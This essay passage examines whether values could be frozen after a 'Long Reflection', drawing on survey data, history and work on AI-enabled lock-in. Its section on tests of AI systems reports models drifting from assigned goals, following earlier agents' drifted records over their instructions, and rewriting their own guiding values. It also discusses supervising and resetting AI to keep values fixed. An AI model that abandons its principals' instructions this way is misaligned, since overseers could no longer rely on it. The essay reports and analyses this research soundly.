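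That result is fairly typical. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the questions, and on most questions they estimate that less than 1 per cent of adults underwent lasting change in two years. In a second analysis, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), they treated each group of respondents separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. Settled views fitted best in 71 per cent of these and lasting change in 16 per cent, with the rest unclear. Only three questions showed signs of lasting change in every group, and none of them concerned a value. They were about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun in the home.

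Small changes can still add up. If 1 per cent of adults changed their minds for good every two years, about 22 per cent would have done so at least once in 50 years of adult life. The method in the 2020 paper also would not detect a shift of the whole population in the same direction.

Longer studies find more change, though still not much. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used surveys that had followed some people for decades, and found lasting change on most questions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) reports that the average change was about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, equivalent to roughly half a centimetre in adult height. Its own analysis of 609 questions from five countries compared lasting change within people during the survey with stable differences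 between people. Change within people made up 9.4 per cent of the two combined on the median question, and no more than 26 per cent on any question.

Novelists seem to be similar. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* covers 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999 and finds that slightly more than half of the variation explained by time is better explained by the author's year of birth than by the book's year of publication.

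Attitudes to gay people are the major exception. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) show in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* that the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. They attribute 58 per cent of the rise to change within generations and 37 per cent to younger generations replacing older ones.

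Attitudes to same-sex relationships hardly seemed to change before 1991. More tolerant young people were replacing their elders, but each generation was also becoming less tolerant as it aged, and the two trends nearly cancelled out. From 2002 to 2018, change within generations accounted for 79 per cent of the overall shift in attitudes. Kranjac and Wagmiller cannot say how much of this was due to new marriage laws, to more people having openly gay friends and relatives, or to campaigners presenting it as a civil rights issue.

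So a regime that controlled upbringing would control most ordinary change in values, and even more of it if people stopped dying. But it could not assume that adults would keep a view they had held for decades when law, public argument and personal experience all changed together.

Countries have not been moving towards a common set of values either. In the World Values Survey, people in 76 countries answered the same 40 questions between 1981 and 2022, though not every country took part each time. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the questions. Variation between countries in how justifiable people considered homosexuality rose by 141 per cent. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who listed obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Neighbouring countries,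 however, grew more alike, and the worldwide divergence slowed in the later surveys.

Countries can diverge without moving in opposite directions. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, found that norms had generally loosened but differed widely between societies. On many questions, some countries moved quickly and others hardly moved at all. Forty years is very short compared with a Long Reflection, and nobody in these surveys was trying to reach agreement. Still, the record doesn't support the idea that contact and prosperity alone would bring humanity to one set of values that a freeze could then preserve.

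### Hanson's fear of cultural drift

Hanson thinks a Long Reflection would produce a static society, but he also thinks today's societies are changing dangerously. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that humanity owes its success to cultural evolution, which works only with enough variety and selection to keep up with random change and a changing environment.

By his account, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures three hundred years ago. War, famine and disease often struck them, and when one adopted harmful norms, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures rarely die now that people are rich, healthy and at peace, and activists keep changing norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

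Hanson accepts that technology and business practices still evolve well, because one firm can try a new method and fail without harming the rest. But a couple can hardly adopt a marriage norm alone. He thinks such shared norms have been drifting in ways that harm the societies that hold them, and his main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects the world's population to peak and decline, innovation to stop, and fertile, insular groups such as the Amish, whom he describes as doubling every twenty years, to then inherit the world. If they kept doubling at that rate, about 400,000 Amish would become 8 billion in a little under 300 years.

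*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that if the Amish replaced liberal societies, selection would be working exactly as it should, and the change would be a loss only to people who valued what those societies had. Hanson replied that this was his point, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its replacement by a Christian one. This reply makes his position clearer but more modest. He is warning people that they may lose things they love, but the theory of evolution can't be used to determine whether those things are worth keeping, since plenty of norms that helped societies survive, such as taking slaves in war, were terrible.

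The forecast is also open to doubt. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* gives little weight to population projections that run one or two centuries past 2100, and notes that the economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, said his results were "not a forecast". It also quotes the anthropologist Robert Boyd, a leading theorist of cultural evolution, who thinks that scientific institutions have made innovation depend much less on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He allows that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going but doubts that it will arrive in time, though recent progress has weakened the case for that doubt. The Amish may also not stay Amish, because a group that grew to billions would probably split, and some of its branches might become liberal.

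Hanson's claim about lost variety fits the survey evidence only in part. If a single culture now set the world's norms, answers about divorce, obedience and homosexuality should have grown more alike across countries, but they moved apart. Hanson could reply that elites in Lahore and Sydney agree with each other more than other Pakistanis and Australians do, but national averages cannot test that.

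If Hanson is right that shared norms are drifting unchecked, then leaving values alone is risky too, and fixing some decent ones looks more attractive as insurance. But a freeze would remove what is left of the variety he wants to restore. If the fixed values later turned out to lower birth rates or discourage people from maintaining the water supply, there would be no neighbouring culture to take over.

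### Past attempts to hold a culture still

Many societies have tried to keep something unchanged, and they have succeeded best with texts. A scroll of the Book of Isaiah found near the Dead Sea in 1947 is about a thousand years older than the medieval manuscripts that had been the oldest complete copies in Hebrew, yet it differs from them mostly in spelling and small points of wording. Medieval scribes counted words and letters to catch mistakes, and scattered communities held many copies, so no single error or fire could do much harm.

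Readers can preserve every letter of a text and still change what they take it to mean. Exodus demands an eye for an eye. By about 200 CE, rabbis read this as requiring the attacker to pay for the injury, the pain, the medical costs, the lost work and the humiliation. The words stayed the same, but the value people drew from them became much milder. Anyone who wrote down the results of a Long Reflection would face the same problem, because later generations would have to interpret the document using whatever values they had by then.

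Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa family won control of the country in 1600, its government tried to limit guns by restricting gun-making to licensed smiths and ordering few itself. Noel Perrin, who made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), argued that the warrior class disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman. Gun warfare nearly disappeared, but David Howell and other historians have since shown that farmers kept a great many guns to drive off wild boar.

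The policy lasted about 250 years. It could last because one government had beaten its domestic rivals and tightly limited foreign contact, so nobody nearby could exploit the country's weakness. It ended soon after four American warships arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate fell in 1868, and by 1876 the new government had forbidden most samurai to wear their swords in public. Japanese society had changed a good deal even while the policy was in force. Warriors had become officials, and many had fallen into debt to merchants, who were supposed to rank far below them.

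The Old Order Amish are probably the best living example of deliberate resistance to change. They descend from a Christian movement that split from other Anabaptists in 1693. Each congregation has rules about dress, technology and conduct, which its members reaffirm twice a year before communion. It shuns baptised members who break the rules and will not repent. Children leave school after the eighth grade, a right that the US Supreme Court upheld in 1972. They decide as young adults whether to be baptised, and about 85 per cent join the church.

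If Amish families only replaced themselves, losing 15 per cent of each generation would shrink the group to a fifth of its size in ten generations. The group grows because couples often have six or more children. The losses may even help prevent change, since the people most likely to press for it are the ones who leave. But this form of suppression requires somewhere for them to go, which a worldwide freeze would not provide. The Amish also depend on a larger society that defends the country and protects their religious freedom. The last Amish congregation in Europe, where the group began, merged with the Mennonites in 1937.

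The Amish have also changed. Many now work in shops and small factories instead of on farms, and some congregations allow solar panels or a telephone in a shed. They decide case by case whether a device would weaken the community, so they have preserved their aim of protecting it better than their specific practices.

National constitutions have fared much worse. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), studied those written since 1789 and estimated their life expectancy at 19 years. Only about one in five lasts fifty years. Constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend, more detailed, and drafted with a say from more groups. Being easy to amend helps because people who can change a clause have less reason to throw out the whole document.

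The United States came close to a content freeze in favor of slavery. In March 1861, trying to prevent civil war, Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress power over slavery in the states. The war ended the effort before enough states had ratified the amendment, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery instead. If the earlier amendment had been ratified and had held, slaveholders would have had the kind of protection that supporters of a freeze want for the best values.

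### How reliable a freeze would have to be

These cases lasted decades or centuries, except for the text of Isaiah, which lasted about two thousand years. A freeze at the end of a Long Reflection would have to last much longer. If its chance of failing in each generation is *q*, and failures are independent, its chance of surviving *n* generations is (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose a freeze has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each 25-year generation, which would be extraordinarily good for a human institution. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years, or 400 generations, would be 0.999 to the 400th power, about two in three. Over a million years, or 40,000 generations, the chance falls to about 4 in 10^18. The same calculation applies to a value that everyone holds at first. If 99.9 per cent of those who hold it keep it in each generation and nobody returns to it, a third of the population will have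 abandoned it after 10,000 years.

For the freeze to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years, its chance of failing in each generation could be no more than about one in four million (2.5 × 10^−7). If constitutions failed at a constant rate, a life expectancy of 19 years would mean that 73 per cent of them failed in each generation, about three million times that limit.

Nobody could show in advance that a freeze was this reliable. If a system has run for *n* generations without failing, we can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*. The 80 or so generations since the Isaiah scroll would rule out rates above about 4 per cent, and even that is generous, because people remember the texts that survived and forget those that did not. Ruling out rates above one in four million would take 12 million generations without a failure, or about 300 million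 years. A thousand societies running the same freeze at the same time could gather the evidence in 300,000 years, but only if they did not influence one another.

The failure rate might not stay constant. If it started at 0.1 per cent and fell by a tenth each generation, the total risk over all future time would be only about 1 per cent. Ord's arithmetic for extinction works the same way. A freeze might well grow safer as the last people who remembered other values died and their books went unread. But the same forgetting would protect a mistaken freeze just as well, and after a few centuries there might be nobody left who could recognise the mistake.

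## Whether AI could hold values fixed

A freeze meant to last a million years would need a failure rate of no more than about one in four million per generation. Human institutions fail far more often, largely because people die, learn from one another imperfectly and disobey. If AI could take over remembering and applying a society's values, premise 4 might be true even though no past attempt to stop values from changing has come close to that rate.

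In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that AI could hold values fixed. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that AGI would let an institution preserve almost any set of values in fine detail and pursue it competently for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They address whether this would be feasible and say little about whether anyone would do it.

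### What counts as lock-in

In *The Precipice*, Ord describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that this depends on who is meant to be able to change them. Suppose a ruler designs successors who have full legal power to repeal his laws but will never want to. In one sense the successors could change the laws, but they never will.

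Under their own definition, a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if it was really uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Values are locked in worldwide when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. The probabilities are those an extremely well-informed observer would give, so a society could be locked in without knowing it.

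On this definition, the ruler's successors are locked in. The same is true of a society that reflected for ten thousand years, reached an answer that satisfied everyone, and is still willing to hear objections, though none arise. Finnveden and colleagues count this as a drawback, because the definition puts such a society in the same class as a dictator who fixes his first guess. A very successful Long Reflection might also produce lock-in without a freeze. People would keep the values for the same reasons they adopted them, so only someone who doubted this would want a content freeze.

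In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows but still finds the term awkward. No sharp line separates lock-in from other events with lasting effects, and what gets locked in can still change. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change a great deal, but the long-run future could still depend on which country had won.

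### Storing values in minds

Writing preserves only a little of what its author thought. Nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have said about dilemmas that new technologies have created. Finnveden and colleagues argue that with AGI, people could store whole minds instead. If engineers learn to copy a human brain into software (whole-brain emulation), an institution could store copies of its founders' minds and ask them about each new case. Otherwise, an AI system could question the founders at length about difficult cases until it understood what they meant, and the institution could store that system.

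Stored data decays, but redundancy can correct this. Suppose there are three copies of every bit, and each copy has a one in a million chance of flipping between inspections. If inspectors always restore the majority value, an error survives only when at least two of the three copies flip, a chance of about three in a trillion. More efficient codes give the same protection with much less extra storage. Engineers can protect a computation similarly by running each part several times on different hardware and passing on the most common result. If the original computation takes *w* steps, the protected one takes a number proportional to *w* log *w*, which is practical even when *w* is enormous.

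This assumes that errors happen independently. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would also keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. If each of 20 sites independently had a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing them all in the same year would be 10^−40. In practice, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase the values.

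The institution also needs AI systems that will act on the stored values. Getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, known as the alignment problem, is still unsolved. Finnveden and colleagues think a freeze requires solving only an easier version of it. The systems could be roughly as capable as humans. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid others to build faster ones. Their values would not have to match the founders' exactly, since the founders might still prefer an AI that shared most of their values to hundreds of human generations, each passing the values on imperfectly. If alignment proves impossible, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, rather than human politics continuing as before.

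Even a well-aligned system has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might change its values. The proposed remedy is to keep an untouched copy of the original mind and start it afresh whenever a hard case comes up, telling it only what it needs to know to judge that case. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. Other systems would do the everyday work under supervision and regular testing, and the institution could return them to an earlier state if their aims seemed to have shifted.

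Several fresh copies could also judge the same case and take a majority vote. Suppose there are five independent judges, and each is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong only if three, four or five of them are wrong together, which has a probability of

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985,

or about once in 100,000 cases. With nine judges it would happen about once in 80 million cases.

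Voting cannot correct a bias that all the judges share. If the founders had a blind spot that leads every copy to the same wrong answer in one case out of a thousand, the majority will be wrong at least that often, however many judges there are. Copies of one mind have far more in common than the members of any human jury, so most of their mistakes may well be shared. Starting afresh stops small errors from building up, but it also prevents any judge from learning from an earlier mistake.

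Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about preserving information and about protecting a dominant institution from disruption, though that protection depends on how the institution deals with rivals. They are less sure that AI systems could be aligned and then stay aligned. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They estimate that an institution could "more likely than not" eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

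They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long without developing any further. Setting aside the chance of meeting aliens, they also think a society could probably be stable for a trillion years, and put the probability at 20 per cent or more. These are informed guesses, and a society that relied on them to fix its values would be accepting odds that might be only a little better than even.

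### "Respect persons" when minds can be copied

Suppose a Long Reflection ends with a rule to respect persons, and an AI system stores it perfectly. The founders have discussed thousands of cases with the system and agree that the rule forbids killing and slavery, requires consent to medical treatment, and gives everyone one vote. They think of AI systems as tools, and nobody can yet copy a human mind. A century later, a woman called Mara makes 999 copies of herself.

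If each copy gets a vote, anyone who doubled the number of her copies every day could outvote a population of 10 billion after 34 days. If only the original Mara can vote, 999 thinking beings who remember voting all their lives would lose that right. Mara and her copies could share one vote, but they would soon disagree about how to cast it.

Consent is no easier to settle. Before the copying, Mara agreed that her copies would do dull work for a day and that she would then erase them. Each copy wakes up remembering that she agreed. If a copy is a new person, nobody could consent on her behalf, and erasing her is killing. If she is still Mara, then Mara loses one day's memories when the copy is erased, and she consented to that.

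The stored rule contains no answer, because the founders lived in a world where every person had one body, one stream of memories and one life to plan. Copying separates these, and the founders never had to decide which of them they were respecting. Something similar has already happened to the rule against killing. Doctors used to treat the end of breathing and heartbeat as death, until ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed counting such patients as dead. Whether a doctor who switched off the ventilator was killing someone depended on whether people defined death by the loss of heartbeat or the loss of brain function, which used to happen together.

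A stored founder could at least give an answer about Mara, which no text could do. But that answer might be a new decision that the founder's earlier values did not determine. Two founders who both helped to write the rule, and who have forgotten nothing, might still disagree. One might conclude that she had always cared about every being that can suffer, and the other that he had always cared about whole lives.

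Hamilton and Madison, MacAskill's two ghosts, disagreed in much the same way. They wrote most of the *Federalist* essays defending the Constitution in 1787 and 1788. By 1791 Hamilton was arguing that it allowed Congress to create a national bank, and Madison that it did not. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating one. An institution that wanted to consult Madison would have to choose which year's version of him to store.

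The institution could keep its rulings stable by holding a vote among its stored founders and applying the result permanently to Mara and everyone like her. But the founders would be adding to their values as well as applying them, and a close vote might have gone the other way if someone had summarised the facts differently.

The rule might also apply to the judges themselves. The institution decides each case by starting copies of a mind, hearing their views, and then resetting them or switching them off. Finnveden and colleagues admit that some of their methods would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too, though designers may be able to build minds that such treatment would not harm. If the judges decided that they were persons themselves, the rule might forbid the method used to keep it fixed.

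### When the world turns out to contain different things

An AI system would face a deeper version of this problem if it learned that it had been wrong about what the world is made of. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being an agent's model of what exists and how it behaves. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), he imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and need not appear in the basic description at all. The wording of the goal has not changed, but the agent cannot act on it until it translates the goal into the terms of quantum physics.

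Engineers could avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal in terms of its own inputs, such as a reward signal, which it receives whichever theory it believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the signal is only a stand-in for those effects, which the agent might learn to manipulate.

De Blanc proposes a map, φ, from the states in the new model to the states in the old one. If *U* gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)). When a new state has no exact match, φ can assign probabilities to several old states. He also uses a second map, from the old model to the new. He chooses the two maps together so that, when they are used to translate between the models, each model's predictions about the results of actions and the agent's observations match the other's as closely as possible.

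De Blanc tests this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it first models as four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched the end squares, and the squares next to them, with their counterparts in the old corridor. It matched the new middle square about half with the old second square and half with the old third. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right-hand end, which is what most people would expect.

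This goal was easy to translate because the right-hand end looks the same in both corridors. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second square, the same map would have given the new middle square a value of about one half, although nobody had decided that being there was half as good. Mara's copies may be more like the middle square than the end. Each resembles Mara in some ways and a stranger in others, so a map based on the closest fit might count each copy as half Mara and half stranger, which hardly anyone would defend.

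De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. He hoped it would lead others to work on the problem. Finnveden and colleagues consider shifts in the meaning of concepts an especially difficult source of drift, because most goals depend on other concepts. Error correction does not prevent this drift, which can occur even when every bit is intact and every computation is correct.

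### Telling drift from learning

Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that new information has changed an AI system's values, when it should only have helped the system to apply them:

1. The system now wants something that clearly contradicts an unambiguous statement of its original values.
2. An accurate summary of its new aims would convince a less informed copy that it had abandoned a rule the copy never wanted broken.
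3. Its verdict depends on the order in which it heard the arguments, or on something else that it considers irrelevant itself.

Erasing Mara's copies would not clearly contradict the founders' statement, because they never mentioned copies. But a less informed founder who heard that the institution now let people erase hundreds of copies every evening might be horrified, even if a fuller account would have persuaded her. Real moral progress could cause the same alarm. If an uninformed copy of Aristotle learned that a better-informed copy had concluded that nobody is a slave by nature, he would probably report that something had gone badly wrong. The proposed test relies on the judgment of earlier holders who lack the later holders' information, so it will stop some moral discoveries as well as drift.

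The third sign is the trouble Ruth had with the two arguments about impartiality, where her conclusion depended on which she heard first. Finnveden and colleagues would give several copies of an AI the evidence in different orders and let them compare their conclusions. They expect this to greatly reduce the arbitrariness, but not necessarily to remove it. If the copies split as the two versions of Ruth did, the result of a vote would depend on how many had heard each argument first.

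If the judges still disagreed, a sufficiently cautious institution could choose a safe option that was not the best, and keep the troublesome argument away from its systems in future. It could go further and ban any philosophy that might change its values. Even incoherent values could then survive, because nobody would be able to find the incoherence. If the institution never wanted to face a new dilemma, it could also halt technological development and all other social change.

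Finnveden and colleagues think that technological progress on its own is unlikely to cause drift. But in Mara's case an invention created a dilemma that took philosophical work to resolve, which suggests that technological progress is harder to separate from philosophy than their view implies. An institution that banned philosophy but kept inventing things would keep facing dilemmas that it had forbidden itself to think through. Full stability might therefore require banning both, but a civilisation that banned invention before it learned to leave the Earth would die with the planet, probably within one or two billion years.

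They also mention that careful philosophy might lead all institutions to similar conclusions, whatever values they began with. Only institutions that refused to do the philosophy could then keep different values. The guardians of a successful Long Reflection should have little to fear from this, because more philosophy should confirm what the reflection found. If the guardians felt they had to ban further philosophy anyway, they could not have much confidence in the result.

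### Immortal rulers, designed successors and edited minds

MacAskill describes several other ways in which AI and the technologies that follow it could make values last.

People might stop dying, which would remove one source of change in values. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The evidence on how much difference death makes is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Living adults also change their minds, as many Americans did about same-sex relationships, so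 immortality would slow changes in values but probably not stop them.

People might also design their successors. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's. A dictator who designed his subjects would not need to spy on them, because they would sincerely approve of him. MacAskill thinks that design could entrench values in a free society too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that new scientific ideas win acceptance because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that designed its successors to share its morals might unintentionally end that progress. Designed successors could not drift from those morals by misremembering an old rule or picking up new tastes from rich merchants.

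With a good enough understanding of minds, people might be able to edit their own. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party member might prove her loyalty by making it irreversible. Social pressure might lead others to make themselves unable to reconsider a view that their neighbours find repugnant. Some of these changes would include a desire to keep them in place, such as a wish to obey a certain religious teacher and to go on wishing it. However, what this loyalty requires could still change, because if the teacher changed her doctrine, her followers would adopt the new one.

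None of these methods has to be perfect at the start. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, a government that is secure for 10 years uses them to become secure for the next 20, then for 40, and so on. At that rate, it would need 17 terms to last a million years. Even with a 1 per cent chance of failing in each term, it would have an 84 per cent chance of lasting that long. The calculation assumes that the period of security can keep doubling, which no government has shown.

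Finnveden and colleagues also expect that an institution could gradually become more stable and decide what to fix as it went along. A Long Reflection that involved everyone might do this, but so might a small group that held on to power.

### Software rot

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson objected that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubted that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind that learning did not change.

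Software rots because each new feature makes more parts of a program depend on one another, until another change takes more work than starting again. Hanson said in a podcast that "large systems that have been modified end up harder to modify" (summarised by the software company Scalable Path in *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, 2025). He thinks very few systems survive 40 to 50 years without being completely replaced.

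Human organisations are weaker evidence than they seem that change can't be stopped. A firm may last for centuries, but it changes because the people who run it are replaced and because it has to please new customers and beat new competitors. An institution that could always consult its original founders would lack one of the main reasons firms change.

The point about rot is more serious, although it does not apply to everything. A stored mind that nobody modifies can stay as it was, provided that engineers can still run it. But the systems that do the daily work have to change with the world, and engineers will eventually have to replace them. One replacement every 50 years would mean 20,000 in a million years. For a 99 per cent chance that every replacement carried the values over intact, each could have at most about a one in two million chance of failing.

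Fresh copies of the original mind could inspect each new system, but after a few thousand years they might have trouble understanding it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could avoid this problem by never improving its AI. They also accept that an AGI's values might be mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, and they propose resets and supervision partly for that reason. Their disagreement with Hanson is therefore mostly about whether such safeguards could make up for this mixing.

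### What tests of AI systems have found

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems keep to a goal. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and others put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, goals that called for different shares. Each model then received news stories and emails from dissatisfied colleagues that pushed it towards the other goal but never directly ordered it to switch.

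The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how much less of its budget each model put into shares that suited its goal than it did without pressure. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when simply told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when simply told to minimise emissions. All of them drifted much less when the instructions added that this was their only goal. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In another version, the models had to pursue one goal for a while as a means to the other. The longer they did so, the worse they were at switching back.

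Models soon improved on this test. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues found almost no drift in newer models over 30 rounds of trading under pressure. But when these models took over from a weaker one that had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction, even though they still had the original instructions. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. When the researchers reversed the instructions halfway through a further test, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. In both tests, the record of past behaviour often influenced models more than their current instructions did.

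This could be a problem for the plan to consult fresh copies of a founder. A fresh judge would need to know how earlier judges had decided similar cases. If those rulings had gradually strayed from the original values, the new judge might follow the rulings, much as the trading models did. Keeping the old rulings from the judge would prevent this, but new rulings might then contradict old ones.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running AI agents, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business, in some runs for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. The meltdowns had no clear link to how full the model's working memory was. Average performance is therefore a poor guide to whether a system could preserve values for a very long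 time, since a single collapse might be enough to lose them.

The models in these tests stayed the same while they worked. Further training changes a model, and it can weaken some values while leaving others intact. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that researchers gave a fairly small model compassion for animals, which later training in helpfulness eroded but training in coding did not.

The order of training matters too. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added the same short moral reflections to models' training data, either from the beginning or only near the end of the main stage. Models that saw the reflections from the beginning ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while those that saw them late had much the same priorities as models that never did. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that models with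 the same final preferences could differ, depending on their earlier training, in how easily later interventions reversed those preferences. An institution that tested only its AI systems' current preferences could miss this difference.

AI systems can also revise their own stated values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own guiding instructions in 54 runs. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model. But in 22 runs, the model dropped the vocabulary that an earlier version of its instructions had used for at least one of four core values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty.

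One run with GPT-4o lasted 101 versions. When the model compared answers written under successive versions of its instructions, its preference always depended on which answer came first, so the rewriting had apparently made no difference that the model could detect. Stroganov measured the content of the instructions, not the models' behavior, and a model that drops the word for a value from its instructions may still act on that value.

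These results are very weak evidence about whether AI could hold values fixed for a million years. Menon and colleagues ran each newer model ten times for 30 rounds under pressure, or 300 rounds per model. Even if no model had drifted and the rounds had been independent, this would rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent per round. The failures also don't show that a freeze is impossible. The two trading studies came out less than a year apart, and developers have since released more capable models than either tested. The results are more useful as a guide to what could go wrong, since better systems might still follow a bad precedent or lose a value during later training.

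Success in the trading tests was also unusually easy to measure, because the researchers knew which shares each goal required. Broader goals have no such measure. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that evaluators still have no general criterion for goal drift and cannot reliably tell it from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives.

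Testers could learn much more about an AI guardian than anyone can learn about a human institution. In the time a human society takes to raise one generation, they could run a million copies of the AI through simulated centuries, which would give them enough trials to support a claim of near-perfect reliability. But they could simulate only dilemmas they had thought of, and the founders who agreed to respect persons had not imagined anyone like Mara.

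## Whether a freeze could survive competition

Even if AI guardians kept a society's values intact, the society could lose to its rivals. Groups with other values might grow faster, fight better or settle more of space, until the people with the frozen values held little or no territory. This could happen without anyone changing their mind. To halt value change, people would therefore have to store and teach their values reliably, and also control their rivals or be safe from them.

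### How foragers lost to farmers

Farming feeds more people on the same land than foraging does. Suppose a valley can support 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. If the two groups fight over it, the farmers can win even if it takes five of them to defeat one forager. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, take up farming or die, and nearly everyone ended up farming.

Guive Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that most people would probably not have chosen farming, since early farmers were worse fed than foragers and had more diseases. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. A band that refused to farm could still have lost its hunting grounds, even if it kept its values.

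Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied don't count, and neither do markets or elections that people set up on purpose.

Competition could produce such a future by making one set of practices permanently advantageous, which might happen if technology stopped advancing. It could also change what the competitors want, so anyone who later gained the power to choose would choose differently. For example, digital minds that could copy themselves might evolve very quickly. Copies that enjoyed work more, or were more afraid of doing it badly, would displace the others.

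This seems remote today because societies get away with many choices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and would probably help their economies. They can do so partly because most people live well above subsistence, which may not last if growth has limits and populations keep rising. Technology also changes so fast that no set of institutions has time to win out before conditions change again. If a society banned invention to keep its values stable, any rivals that kept inventing would overtake it. If they all stopped inventing, technological change would no longer interrupt selection.

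### Bostrom's case for coordinated control

Bostrom made an early and influential version of this argument in his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*. He challenged the belief that evolution tends to produce more valuable forms of life by describing two futures in which civilisation grows more complex and productive but loses everything people care about.

In one scenario, people upload their minds and then hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it better. Eventually the economy is full of intelligent activity, but nobody is conscious. In the other, minds remain conscious but lose their leisure, because minds that only work outcompete those that spend time and energy on humour, art, dancing and friendship. Humans may have evolved some of these pleasures as displays of health or talent, but future minds might prove their abilities with less effort,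 perhaps by submitting to an inspection.

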